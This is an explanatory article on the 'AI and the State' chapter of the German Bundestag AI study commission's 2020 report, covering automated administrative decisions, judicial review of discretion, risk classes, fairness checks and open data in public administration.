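# "AI and the State" in the 2020 report of the German Bundestag's Study Commission on Artificial Intelligence

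## The commission, the project group and its report

"AI and the State" (*KI und Staat*) is chapter C.III of a German parliamentary report on artificial intelligence (AI) that appeared in October 2020. It covers how public authorities use AI, or might soon use it, in government offices, cities, policing, defence and the protection of computer networks. A subgroup called project group 2 wrote the chapter, which begins on page 190 of document 19/23700 of the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament.

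### A commission to advise lawmakers

The report came from a study commission (*Enquete-Kommission*), a body of members of parliament and outside experts that studies a subject and recommends action to lawmakers. It passes no laws, and neither parliament nor government has to follow its advice. The usual English names can mislead. The journal article *Künstliche Intelligenz parlamentarisch (mit)gestalten*, which is about the technical futures that past study commissions described, calls these commissions "committees of inquiry" in its English subtitle. In the Bundestag, a committee of inquiry investigates possible wrongdoing, usually by the government.

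The Bundestag set up the AI commission, titled "Artificial Intelligence – Social Responsibility and Economic, Social and Ecological Potential", on 26 June 2018, according to the official English executive summary of the final report (Bundestag 2020). The stated reasoning was that AI would change working and private life far more drastically than before, and that politics had to shape this change because stopping it was neither possible nor sensible. To do so, Germany and Europe would have to take a leading role in developing and using the technology. The Bundestag therefore asked the commission to reach a common understanding of AI, examine its present and future effects on different areas of society, and jointly draft recommendations for lawmakers.

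Nineteen members of the Bundestag and nineteen experts sat on the commission. Andreas Steier, a Christian Democrat who took part from September 2018, describes them as specialist politicians from every parliamentary group and experts from business, science and society. They met 94 times, including subgroup sessions, according to Schröder and Röspel (2020), two members who compiled a reader of extracts from the report. The commission's full report ran to about 800 pages. In the press release SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020), Röspel, who spoke on AI for the Social Democrats (SPD), said the 38 members had debated, analysed and sometimes quarrelled.

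While the commission worked, the federal government was updating its AI strategy, the European Commission had published a White Paper on AI, and a separate German body, the Data Ethics Commission, had made its own proposals. Some members of parliament worried that events would overtake the commission. In a parliamentary question that the research ministry answered in April 2020 (Bundestag, 2020), they urged the government to act promptly on the commission's recommendations and warned against decisions in the meantime that could harm the common good.

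Because the subject was so broad, the commission split into six project groups: business; the state; health; work, education and research; mobility; and the media. Each wrote its own part of the final report. The members then identified the topics that had come up in all the groups, such as data, law and ethics, and gathered them in a general report (*Mantelbericht*) at the front. The commission's views on public authorities are therefore in more than one place. The survey of the law on automated administrative decisions is in the general report, on pages 76 and 77. The group on work covered job centres and welfare offices. The rest is in chapter C.III.

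### Learning systems and algorithmic decision systems

The commission deliberately described AI rather than defining it, because members repeatedly complained that the term was awkward and emotionally charged and raised exaggerated hopes and fears. The passage that Schröder and Röspel reprint from page 48 describes an AI system as an intelligent system, designed by people and made of hardware, software or both, that takes in and analyses data to solve complex problems.

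The report then narrows this to learning systems, meaning software whose behaviour is derived from data by training. To build a spam filter, for example, programmers could write a list of forbidden words by hand. For a learning filter, they instead supply many messages already sorted into wanted and unwanted, and a training procedure identifies which features separate the two. The programmers' initial setup is only the basis for the filter's later behaviour. Pages 48 and 49 also describe learning systems as adapting continuously, which fits a filter that keeps training on its users' corrections better than one trained only once. From page 50 onwards, the report uses "AI system" to mean "learning AI system".

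An algorithmic decision system, or ADM system, is software that makes a decision about a case or recommends one to an official. For example, a town hall might use an ADM system to read applications for residents' parking permits. The system could issue a permit itself, or it could mark an application as doubtful and propose a refusal to the clerk.

The two terms overlap, but neither contains the other. The parking program might consist entirely of rules that a programmer copied from the town's by-law, with no learning involved, while the spam filter learns but does not decide anyone's application. When a learning system takes part in a decision about a citizen, people often cannot trace how it reached its result. The commission noted this early in the general report, and for this reason the members saw no place, for the time being, for learning systems in decisions where the law leaves officials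 discretion.

The commission also limited how far ahead it would look. It judged in its general report (p. 50) that no AI system came anywhere near human abilities, that scientists disagreed about how near one could ever come, and that this was very unlikely to happen in the short or medium term. The members therefore concentrated on narrow systems ("weak AI", in the report's term) that were already in use or could realistically come into use within a few years. The commission reached this view in 2020, two years before chat assistants built on large language models reached the general public. The focus on narrow systems suited the group on the state well enough, since authorities usually have to decide whether to buy a particular program for a particular task.

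### Project group 2

Anke Domscheit-Berg of the Left Party chaired project group 2, on AI and the state, which met from February to September 2019. Each of the six parliamentary groups chaired one of the six project groups, so her post did not mean that her party had a majority. The Bundestag's official list of members, *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), lists thirteen full members and four deputies for the group. It dates from 12 June 2020, nine months after the group's last meeting, so it may not fully match attendance in 2019. Each outside expert appears under a parliamentary group, next to the politicians.

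| Parliamentary group | Full members | Deputy members |
|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU (Christian Democrats) | Christoph Bernstiel, Alexander Filipović (expert), Jörg Müller-Lietzkow (expert), Stefan Sauer, Sebastian Wieczorek (expert) | none |
| SPD (Social Democrats) | Saskia Esken, Jan Kuhlen (expert), Lena-Sophie Müller (expert) | Siemtje Möller |
| AfD (Alternative for Germany) | Peter Felser, Marc Jongen | none |
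| FDP (Free Democrats) | Carl-Julius Cronenberg | Manuel Höferlin |
| The Left | Anke Domscheit-Berg (chair) | Katharina Zweig (expert) |
| Greens | Tabea Rößner | Stefan Heumann (expert) |

Germany's governing parties at the time, the CDU/CSU and the SPD, held eight of the thirteen full seats, counting their experts, and the chair's party held one.

Because the state uses or could use AI for so many purposes, the project group divided again into three working groups. The first covered public administration. The second covered smart cities (towns that use networked data to run services such as traffic control) and open data (official data published for anyone to use). The third had the widest brief, covering internal security (policing, border protection and public safety within the country), defence and IT security.

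Project group 2 finished its meetings and published a summary of its results before the pandemic. From spring 2020 the commission met by video or in hybrid sessions, dropped its planned focus groups and cancelled a trip to Russia and Finland.

### How the chapter is built

Chapter C.III takes up roughly fifty of the report's 800 pages. It opens with a summary (pages 190 to 194) and an introduction, followed by recommendations that apply to all three fields (from page 198). The reports of the three working groups start on page 201, and each includes further recommendations for its own field.

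The section numbering restarts with the working groups, so the chapter has two sections numbered 3.1. One is in the common catalogue and discusses how far officials simply follow a machine's recommendations. The other belongs to the third working group and covers public safety. The English executive summary marks some references to the common catalogue with a Roman "I" to avoid confusion.

Much of the common catalogue concerns the way an authority should go about choosing, buying, checking and explaining an AI system. The group wanted authorities to follow a standard process from purchase to operation, with a classification by risk at its base, and to test regularly whether decisions discriminate. Other items are about the capacity of the state itself:

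- Federal ministries should keep track of how other authorities and other countries use AI, and authorities with experience of it should exchange what they have learned in an organised way.
- Staff who take decisions with the help of ADM systems, where an error could do more than trivial harm, need training in how machine learning works in general. They should understand that its results are statistical and know how to interpret them.
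- A Social Innovation Fund should pay for AI applications that serve the common good. The group had public administration in mind, but also education, health, the environment, mobility and consumer protection.
- Citizens' groups, welfare associations and disability associations should join the debate early, before an authority has fixed a system's criteria and chosen its data. Where a system could affect someone's fundamental rights, the group wanted society involved in every case.

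The last of these is more demanding than it looks, because the group was asking authorities to open the choice of criteria and data to outsiders. That choice is often made inside a software project, whereas most public consultation happens later, once there is a draft to comment on.

The working groups' reports are more specific. The first group, on administration, envisaged free services in several languages, available at any hour, with less paperwork for applicants and more time for officials to advise people in person. The second wanted a legal framework for cities to use AI to support their decisions, and funding for pilot projects that take account of the size, location and economic strength of German towns and regions. The third weighed security against civil liberties and had the chapter's sharpest disagreements, over policing and autonomous weapons.

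None of the three working groups focused on the justice system, so the chapter has no separate treatment of, for example, software that helps judges or prosecutors. The general report does discuss courts as a check on the administration's use of AI. Article 19 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, lets people challenge the state's measures in court, and judges can review how an authority used its discretion only if they can see the considerations behind its decision.

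The executive summary, which draws selectively on the whole report, includes five recommendations from chapter C.III. They concern research into how machine recommendations influence officials, regular checks for discrimination, easier public services, proportionality in public safety, and a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

### How the report records disagreement

Members who did not accept the majority's text could add a signed dissenting opinion (*Sondervotum*) to the report, and other members could reply. The final report contains 71 dissenting opinions and six replies. That is a large number for a commission of 38 people, and it somewhat qualifies the idea that the members developed the recommendations jointly.

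The executive summary shows how the system works. Where a dissent applies, a footnote at the head of the chapter names the parliamentary group behind it, the passages it concerns and the people who signed. There are three such footnotes:

- The CDU/CSU dissented on the summary's chapter on data and on the legal recommendations of the general report. Fourteen people signed. Four of them were full members of project group 2: Filipović, Müller-Lietzkow, Sauer and Wieczorek.
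- The Left dissented on the chapter on business and work. The signatories were Petra Sitte, Jessica Tatti and the expert Florian Butollo, none of whom sat in project group 2.
- The CDU/CSU dissented on the chapter on people and society, and on the media group's recommendations about media markets. Sauer and Wieczorek were among the twelve signatories.

None of the three dissents is explicitly directed at chapter C.III. The third comes closest, because it concerns the summary's chapter on people and society, which repeats the state group's recommendation on checks for discrimination. But it is directed at recommendations on media markets, so the disagreement was probably about those. The first is more relevant to the state, since authorities that train AI systems on personal data depend on the data protection rules that the general report discusses. The footnotes list who signed the dissents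 but don't give their reasons.

The executive summary and the reader by Schröder and Röspel do not show which of the other dissents concern chapter C.III or who signed them. The reader's extracts from the chapter include no dissent, but that is weak evidence that none exists, because its editors, a trade unionist and a Social Democrat, chose passages for their relevance to working life and, as they say, partly by Schröder's personal preference.

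The majority's own text shows some disagreement. According to the summary of chapter C.III (p. 194), the project group agreed on outlawing lethal autonomous weapons internationally but not on whether negotiations should aim at a ban. The executive summary calls sorting AI systems into risk classes in advance "controversial".

Project group 2 published a summary of its results in December 2019. The commission released such a summary at the end of each phase of project group work to keep the public informed. The December summary gives only the results that the majority supported. The outvoted members' signed dissents came out ten months later, with the final report.

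## Automated decisions and official discretion

In German law, how far software may take part in an official decision depends mainly on how much room the statute leaves the authority. In a bound decision, the law fixes the outcome once certain conditions hold, and lawmakers usually signal this with words such as "must" or "has to". Where they write "can", the authority normally has discretion to choose between several lawful outcomes. A margin of assessment lets the authority judge whether the conditions themselves are met. An examiner who grades a state examination, for example, judges whether an answer is good enough, and courts largely defer to that judgment. Such margins are rare, and courts usually decide for themselves what a vague word like "necessary" means.

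It also matters whether a person still makes the decision. In a fully automated decision, no official looks at the case before the notice goes out, while in decision support, software makes a recommendation and an official decides.

### Three provisions on full automation

The commission named three provisions that allow full automation (general report, p. 76). Parliament passed all of them in 2016 as part of a law to modernise taxation.

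| Provision | Field | Condition for full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Section 35a, Administrative Procedure Act (VwVfG) | General administration | Another legal provision permits it, and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment |
| Section 31a, Social Code Book X (SGB X) | Social benefits | Nothing about the case gives reason for an official to handle it |
| Section 155(4), Fiscal Code (AO) | Taxes | Nothing about the case gives reason for an official to handle it |

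The *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz* in the online law collection lexmea still had section 35a in this form in April 2026. The section does not authorize automated decisions by itself, because each field also needs its own legal provision. The broadcasting fee rules contain one, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, which lets the regional broadcasters issue fee notices without human involvement, again only where they have no discretion or margin of assessment.

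Automation can also miss facts that nobody thought to ask about. Section 31a therefore requires authorities to consider relevant information from the applicant that the automatic procedure would not pick up. A document of the Baden-Württemberg state parliament (Landtag) contains an amendment to the state's procedure act that includes the same duty and a local version of section 35a.

The commission concluded that full automation was possible only for bound decisions, and only where a law expressly provides for it. This accurately summarizes section 35a, but the other two provisions do not mention discretion. A discretionary case will usually give an official a reason to step in, since somebody has to weigh the circumstances, though this is an interpretation and is not stated in the text. The difference matters for welfare offices, which follow the Social Code rather than section 35a.

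### The argument from judicial review

The commission gave a constitutional reason for keeping learning systems, at least for now, out of decisions that leave the authority room. In the passage that Schröder and Röspel reprint from pages 76 and 77, it has three steps:

1. People can have a court review any measure of the state (Article 19(4) of the Basic Law).
2. Where there is discretion or a margin of assessment, the court has to know the authority's main considerations.
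3. Neural networks and other learning systems do not, so far, reveal such considerations.

The constitutional guarantee of judicial review is hardly in dispute. When judges review discretion, they check whether the authority stayed within the limits of the law and used its discretion for the purpose the law intended. They do not decide the case afresh or replace a lawful outcome with one they would have preferred.

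Courts need to know the authority's considerations because their review is limited in this way. In a bound decision, a judge can check the conditions again from scratch, so it makes little difference whether a clerk or a neural network checked them first. With discretion, granting and refusing may both be lawful, so the judge has to look for mistakes in the reasoning. The court asks for reasons that the authority adopts as its own and can defend, and it would have to ask the same of an authority that uses AI. An official's thinking is also hidden from the court, and officials may write their reasons after making up their minds, but the court reviews the stated reasons and does not ask for a record of brain activity.

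The claim about learning systems is the weakest part of the argument because it is too broad. Training can also produce a short decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that anyone can read. The commission's own project group on business saw hybrid systems that learn such trees as a promising approach (p. 128). Project group 2 nevertheless wrote that authorities currently could not use AI with a learning component for decisions that required an explanation or involved discretion (p. 201). Both the group and the general report limited the claim to the present, so the members apparently saw the obstacle as a technical one that research might remove.

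Explanation methods make automated decisions only partly transparent. A common type changes the inputs slightly and uses the resulting change in output to calculate how much each input contributed. An official might learn that a missing letter from the landlord lowered an applicant's score more than anything else. This describes the model, but doesn't explain why the applicant should not get the money. Language models can write a fluent justification for almost any result, but the text may have little to do with how the model reached that result.

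An official who studies the file, treats the recommendation as one piece of information and writes down her own reasons gives the court what it needs. If she only signs the recommendation, the decision formally counts as human and section 35a no longer prevents it, but the file contains no more reasons than before.

The argument is barely needed for full automation in general administration, because Section 35a rules out fully automated discretionary decisions even when the program is perfectly transparent. It matters more for decision support, which the three provisions don't address.

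### One application under two rules

Suppose Ms Arndt, who lives on income support, asks her town for 900 euros to hire a removal van. Her landlord has not given her notice, but she wants to leave her fourth-floor flat because her son has severe asthma and the building has no lift.

Under the first rule, the town must pay moving costs of up to 1,000 euros if the applicant receives income support, the new rent is within the local limit and she submits a quote. The program finds her in the benefits register, compares the new rent of 610 euros with the limit of 650 and reads the quote for 900 euros. All the conditions hold, so it approves that amount, and her asthma is irrelevant to the decision. A learning component might help to read the scanned quote, and if it misread 900 as 9,000, anyone could find the mistake by looking at the document. If the new rent were 670 euros, the program would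 refuse, and a judge could check the refusal by comparing the rent with the limit.

Under the second rule, the town "can" pay removal costs for people on income support, so an official has to consider the boy's health, the stairs, whether relatives could help and how the town has treated similar cases. A learning system trained on 5,000 earlier applications puts the chance of approval at 30 percent and recommends refusal, mainly because past applicants without notice from their landlord seldom got the money. If the official simply adopts this recommendation, his only reason will be that applications like Ms Arndt's usually fail. He will not have considered the boy's asthma, and a court would probably overturn the refusal because the town never exercised its discretion. If he reads the doctor's letter and refuses because her brother owns a van, she may still disagree, but a judge can review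 his reasons.

Real provisions often lie between these two. Under the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Entlastung der Sozialverwaltung* (2026), a bill from the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the state governments, a welfare office "can" recognise removal costs if it has agreed to them beforehand. If the applicant could not find a home within a reasonable time without this agreement, the office "should" give it when the office itself prompted the move, or when the move is necessary for other reasons and the new home is reasonably priced. In German administrative law, "should" means that the authority must agree in normal cases and may refuse only in unusual ones.

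The bill would also let municipalities waive proof of removal costs up to an amount they set. Flat rates like this replace some of the case-by-case checking, so lawmakers who want more automation can change the rule instead of waiting for better software. But officials applying a flat rate take less account of the circumstances of someone like Ms Arndt.

### When officials follow the recommendation

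The commission noted that no law regulated decision support. It read Article 20(3) of the Basic Law as requiring a statutory basis for state measures that burden people, so the need for a law depended on whether decision support imposed such a burden. A recommendation could itself be a burden if it restricted the official's freedom to decide. The commission reasoned that the more clearly research showed that officials typically follow the machine's recommendations, the stronger the case for treating them as a burden that requires a statutory basis.

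A question of constitutional law therefore depends on how officials behave in their daily work, which the commission did not know. Project group 2 doubted whether officials would contradict AI recommendations often enough to prevent errors, and it called for research into the sociological and psychological effects of these recommendations on officials' autonomy (p. 198).

Such research has to measure more than how often officials agree with the system, because if they follow 95 of 100 recommendations, perhaps those 95 were right. How officials respond to wrong recommendations reveals more, and it also helps to know whether they would have trusted a human adviser just as much.

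An early example from Poland seems to support the group's concern. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) examined a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Job centre staff could change the profile but did so in only 0.58 percent of cases. This figure is useful because it comes from real offices, but it doesn't measure how many of the profiles were wrong.

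Experimental evidence is more mixed. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group all civil servants. The experiments did not find that people followed an algorithm's prediction more readily than an equivalent one from a human expert. In the second experiment, participants followed advice from either source more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group. The civil servants did not do this, but they took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and this may have made them more careful.

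Recommendations can also influence people who don't simply follow them. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Green and Chen had 2,140 lay participants make simulated decisions about pretrial detention and government loans for home improvements. In the loan setting, seeing a risk assessment made participants more cautious about risk, and this shift reduced the aid they granted by 8.3 percent. The participants were not officials and no real money was at stake, but the result is relevant to discretion because an official is supposed to weigh the risk of a bad decision against the purpose of the benefit, and a risk score measures only the risk.

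On this evidence, the commission's test would probably give different results for different systems, depending on whether staff have too little time to question a profile or routinely write their own reasons.

### The right to have a person handle the case

Project group 2 also proposed a right for citizens to object to an AI recommendation and have a person handle their case. Ms Arndt could then ask the town to decide without the 30 percent estimate. She could use this right only if she knew about the estimate, so the right depends on the transparency duties that the group tied to risk classes.

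Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Member states can make exceptions by law if they include suitable safeguards. The regulation expressly guarantees human intervention when an automated decision rests on a contract or consent, but it lets lawmakers choose the safeguards when the decision rests on a statute, as in public administration. Article 22 may not apply if an official makes the final decision.

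In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice broadened what counts as an automated decision under the GDPR in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will pay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan based on such a score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal.

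The court's reasoning is close to the commission's of three years earlier, since both look at how much weight a recommendation carries in practice instead of who formally decides. It is less certain how far the judgment applies to public authorities, because SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, whereas an authority may both run a scoring program and decide on the application. The group's proposal would avoid this uncertainty, because a citizen could object without proving how much the official relied on the machine. But it would mainly help people confident enough to object, and offices would have to keep enough trained staff to take over.

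German tax law already has a modest version of this idea. If taxpayers add information in the designated field of their return, the tax office has a reason to have an official look at it.

### Expected benefits and the motions of September 2020

Despite these reservations, the group wanted authorities to use more AI and expected it to relieve citizens and staff (p. 203). Systems would either make decisions themselves or recommend them, depending on how much discretion the rules left. The group also hoped that AI would make services more accessible and so help people with disabilities take part in society. These benefits were expected, not measured, but many of them do not depend on discretion. For example, software that translates a form or points out a missing document leaves the decision to the official.

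Two opposition parties put forward their own plans shortly before the final report came out. On 8 September 2020, the FDP members Sitta, Brandenburg and colleagues (2020) asked the government for an AI strategy for the administration in *Verwaltung und Behörden zu starken Dienstleistern machen*. Cronenberg and Höferlin, the two FDP politicians from project group 2, were among them. The group envisaged voice assistants on telephone hotlines and software to sort, check and file applications, and wanted new rules to reserve work for humans only where this was legally or practically unavoidable.

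Sitta and colleagues saw the same legal gap as the commission. They argued that decision support lacked rules on quality, transparency and discrimination because section 35a and Article 22 concern only full automation. They asked the government to consider targeted changes to both laws and clauses letting authorities experiment. For the commission, the need for a law depended on whether recommendations burden citizens, while the FDP was at least as concerned that legal uncertainty would keep authorities from using AI.

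A week later, in *Digitaler Staat für mehr Nachhaltigkeit*, the AfD members Cotar, Schulz and Espendiller (2020) called for a faster introduction of AI. But they also wanted authorities to label procedures that AI influences and, much like the commission, to avoid giving AI systems discretion. They proposed a right to opt out of AI-supported procedures, which is broader than a right to object to a single recommendation. They also wanted a bill on fully automating decisions that would update "section 135a" of the Administrative Procedure Act, apparently a misprint for 35a.

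Whether the CDU/CSU's dissent on the general report's legal recommendations also concerned automated decisions is unclear.

### The dispute of 2026

The subject returned to parliament through welfare reform. A government commission on the welfare state presented its recommendations on 27 January 2026, according to a document that Table.Media published. In a motion of 17 March, *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen*, the Left Party members Lemke, Bünger and colleagues (2026) reported that the recommendations included using AI in discretionary decisions, and called this highly problematic.

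Lemke and colleagues made the same argument as the study commission did in 2020, that courts can review a decision only if they can trace how it came about. But they treated opacity as a feature of AI systems in general, without the earlier qualifier "so far". This leaves them open to the objection that decision trees are readable, although it better fits the large language models that authorities now use. It is also not entirely clear what they wanted the government to do, because the demand about partly or fully autonomous decisions has no verb in the preliminary print. The context suggests that they wanted to rule such decisions out.

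Supporters of automation can point to a shortage of staff. The Bundesrat cited a forecast by the Federal Employment Agency that the number of skilled workers will fall by a third within ten years for demographic reasons alone. Some welfare offices already cannot fill their vacancies. The Bundesrat's bill relies on simpler rules, flat rates and data exchange. The federal government rejects the bill, according to the document from Table.Media.

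On 10 June, the Bundestag's digital committee recommended rejecting the Left's motion. The committee's report, *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen* (2026), records the CDU/CSU, AfD and SPD as supporting rejection and the Greens and the Left as opposing it. The SPD thought a bill already before parliament fulfilled the motion's main aims. The AfD, which in 2020 had wanted to keep AI out of discretionary decisions, objected that the motion would slow down competition, innovation and efficiency. None of the reasons in the report deals specifically with discretionary decisions.

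AfD members then asked the government (Bundesregierung) which decisions it considered unsuitable for AI. In its reply of 27 August, *Kriterien und Grenzen für den Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz bei Verwaltungsentscheidungen des Bundes* (2026), the government named none. It referred to section 35a, to the practices prohibited by the EU's AI Act of 2024 and to how severely a decision would affect fundamental rights. It wrote that people had to check AI results and bear the final responsibility. Asked how it would prevent officials from merely approving what the AI proposed, it pointed to the AI Act's article on human oversight.

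The reference to section 35a settles little for the welfare offices at the centre of the dispute, because they work under section 31a of the Social Code. Section 31a does not expressly exclude discretion, and the Bundesrat's bill would not change it.

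## Risk classes, transparency and data

The right to object depends on what authorities disclose. Under project group 2's plan, a system's risk class would determine how much they disclose about it, and authorities would assign a class to every system they use that is based on a statistical model learned from data (pp. 190–191). The group reasoned that the state exercises public power and owes people particular care when a system affects their chance to take part in society, for example through a benefit or a school place.

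### What the class depends on

The working group on administration tied the level of transparency to how serious a system's wrong judgments could be (p. 205). Suppose a town uses a learning system to mark applications for housing benefit that probably contain a mistake, so that an official checks them. A mistaken mark can delay someone's rent money, so the possible harm is more than trivial. In the passage that Schröder and Röspel reprint, this obliges the authority to disclose four things:

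- **Data basis:** the system learned from, say, 20,000 old applications that officials had checked.
- **Type of input:** it uses the applicant's income, rent and household size.
- **Quality of the inputs:** the town states how often these details are missing or out of date.
- **Quality criteria:** the town states how it measures success, for instance by the share of faulty applications that the system finds.

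With this information, a welfare association could notice that officials had already found all 20,000 applications suspicious, so they do not represent other applications well. The disclosures describe the system as a whole, so they do not replace the reasons an official must give for a discretionary decision.

The threshold for requiring these four disclosures is unclear. On page 199 the group demanded them for systems "with high risk", but on page 205 it demanded them for "critical" systems, meaning any whose possible harm is more than trivial. If both terms cover the same systems, a system counts as high risk even when its possible harm is only slightly more than trivial. People could also reasonably disagree about what is trivial, for example when a resident is wrongly refused a parking permit and has to pay 30 euros in fines and go to the town hall.

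The duty to classify also applies only to learned models, although simple rules can do great damage. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of benefit recipients without using machine learning, largely because it spread their annual income evenly over the year. The transparency levels on page 205 would fit such a case better because they apply to algorithmic decision systems in general.

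### Where the model came from

The scheme closely resembles one by Katharina Zweig, a computer scientist and deputy member of the project group. In a study for Germany's consumer federation in early 2019, she and Tobias Krafft sorted decision systems into five classes by how much harm a system could do and how much people depended on its decision. The duties increased with each class, and Zweig and Krafft thought learning systems should not be used in the highest one.

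The second criterion matters for the state because a resident cannot apply for housing benefit in a town of her choice, whereas someone whose bank refuses a loan can try another bank. A public system would therefore often be placed in a higher class than a private one that makes similar mistakes. The rule on page 205 refers only to the severity of errors, but the group's argument about the state's particular duty of care also supports putting public systems in a higher class.

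The Data Ethics Commission, an expert body appointed by the federal government, also proposed five levels. They ranged from no special rules for harmless systems, through transparency duties, approval before use and continuous supervision, to a full or partial ban where the possible harm was untenable. Its report appeared in October 2019, a month after project group 2 had stopped meeting, so it probably did not inspire the group's first draft. The study commission planned to evaluate the report afterwards for the chapters on overarching topics, according to a passage quoted in the Bundesregierung's *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020). Zweig's work is the more likely source because she sat in the group, but the resemblance does not prove it.

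### Systems in the highest class

The project group did not agree on whether the state may use systems of the highest risk class at all. Schröder and Röspel do not reprint either side's reasons. The answer depends largely on how the class is defined. If it contains only systems whose harm no safeguard could make acceptable, as the Data Ethics Commission's top level does, a ban follows from the definition, and the only open question is which systems belong in the class. If it contains the systems that could do the most harm, a ban is a separate decision and would also exclude useful systems.

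It would be hard to decide whether to ban software that helps a youth welfare office estimate which children are in danger. A false alarm can separate a family, and a child can die if the software misses a real danger. Supporters of a ban could argue that the family has no other office to turn to, that the damage is irreversible, and that a court may be unable to find out why the software raised the alarm. Opponents could reply that officials also make terrible mistakes in these cases, and that rejecting a better system would harm people too.

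Parts of the commission's report support each side. The project group on business wrote that a lack of transparency can be a reason not to use a technology, or to use it only within narrow limits to assist a person (p. 128). The general report warned against treating all AI systems as suspect (p. 64). The opponents' argument depends on the system being better, which an authority could test without putting families at risk. Officials would decide as usual, and researchers would compare the system's estimates with what happened later.

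### All systems or only the risky ones

The general report recommended limiting requirements to high-risk applications to keep them proportionate. This is compatible with the duty to classify every learning system, because an authority cannot know which of its systems are high-risk until it has looked at all of them. Classifying a spam filter could take five minutes and end with a note that no further duties apply. The general report also called for transparency requirements to reflect how critical a system is in its particular use, which is the same idea as a risk class.

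If the four disclosures are required wherever harm is more than trivial, authorities would have to make them for many systems that few people would call high-risk. This leaves a smaller conflict with the general report, partly because that report also covered companies, while the project group set stricter standards for the state.

The general report anticipated a European solution and called for Germany to help turn the European Commission's White Paper on AI (*Weißbuch zur Künstlichen Intelligenz*, 2020) into a common EU strategy with certification, approval procedures and voluntary commitments. The White Paper mentioned the Data Ethics Commission's five risk levels but proposed only two, with binding requirements for high-risk systems and voluntary labels for the rest.

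### From purchase to withdrawal

In the group's standard process, which is based on risk classes (p. 198), the authority first defines the system's purpose, quality targets and fairness measures. It assesses the likely consequences, determines what it must disclose, checks that the system is lawful and examines the underlying data. It also establishes the conditions under which the system works and its limits. Once the system is running, the authority keeps evaluating it and, if necessary, adapts, redesigns or stops using it.

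In the housing benefit example, the town might aim to find 80 percent of the faulty applications. If lawmakers changed the income rules two years later, the old applications would no longer be a good guide to the new ones, and the share found might fall to 50 percent. If the town had not set a target at the start, officials could easily get used to the worse result.

Fairness measures have to be chosen early because they can contradict each other. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 100 of the men's applications and 50 of the women's contain a mistake. In each group, the system marks 80 percent of the faulty applications and wrongly marks 4 percent of the correct ones. Judged by these rates, it treats men and women equally. But it marks 116 of the men's applications, 80 of them rightly, and 78 of the women's, 40 rightly. So 69 percent of the marks on men's applications are right,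 compared with only 51 percent of those on women's.

If mistakes are more common in one group and the system is imperfect, the town cannot make all these rates equal at once. It has to choose which kind of equality matters most for this benefit, and should not leave that choice to a software supplier.

The group wanted authorities to ensure that their systems do not discriminate in use, including when humans make decisions with them (p. 191). This is stricter than testing the software alone. For example, a system might flag 100 applications from men and 100 from women, of which 20 in each group really are faulty. A test of the software would find no difference. If officials then rejected 20 of the men's applications and 35 of the women's, the procedure would disadvantage women, and only a check of the final decisions would reveal it. Officials can also make outcomes fairer by correcting a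 skewed system's results.

Checking for discrimination is difficult because it requires information about sex, origin or disability that a benefits office may not have. Data protection law restricts collecting some of this information. The EU's AI Act allows the use of sensitive data to detect and correct discrimination in high-risk systems only under strict conditions.

The group wanted as many officials as possible to understand how AI systems work and how they can discriminate, and it wanted the topic taught in the vocational training and degree courses of future administrators (p. 190). Staff who understand a system are often the first to notice that it is failing. The trade union ver.di had asked for encouragement and protection for people who report such problems. In a table of the union's demands, Schröder rated this one as not taken up by the commission and the demand for a binding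 check for dangers before use as met.

An outside group such as a welfare association might also point out that separated parents often have to estimate the other parent's income, so the system would keep flagging them for something they cannot avoid. The town can easily fix this while it is choosing the criteria and data, which is when the study commission's group wanted associations to join the debate. After the purchase, a fix may require a new contract with the supplier.

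### City data and open data

The second working group, on smart cities and open data, wanted authorities to provide anonymised, machine-readable data without licence restrictions (p. 193). It recommended extending the Open Data Act and considering whether authorities should also publish open-source tools for analysing the data. Without such tools, a small association can do little with a table of millions of traffic counts.

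The group gave high priority to checking data for consistency, integrity and possible distortions, and wanted qualified trust centres or individuals to do this. It also suggested considering whether to require public data centres to be attached to the cities' own computing centres.

A learning system needs good data to be fair, because it picks up distortions along with useful patterns. For example, a city might train a system to plan road repairs using potholes that residents report with an app. Two districts have equally bad roads, but one sends 900 reports and the other sends 100 because fewer people there use the app. The system would recommend nine times as many repairs in the first district. Checking the entries for errors would not help, since every report may be accurate, so someone has to find out which potholes were not reported.

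The recommendation to collect data regularly and store it without gaps has a similar purpose. If a city replaces half its traffic sensors, the counts may change even though the traffic has not.

Opening data can also endanger privacy. In a file of anonymised bus journeys, someone who knows where a neighbour lives and works may be able to find her other trips. The general report noted that trying to identify people in anonymised data was not a crime, and it recommended examining whether to punish deliberate attempts (p. 78). The CDU/CSU dissented from the chapter of legal recommendations that contains this proposal, but may not have objected to the proposal itself. According to the Bundestag's executive summary, the commission expected trustworthy anonymisation methods to increase the amount of training data.

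Much city data belongs to companies that run buses or supply energy. The project group on business discussed requiring companies with public service contracts to share data under the open data rules (p. 121). In 2021 the Bundestag extended the duty to publish open data, but only for federal authorities, so the change hardly affected the cities that the working group had in mind.

### Risk categories in the EU's AI Act

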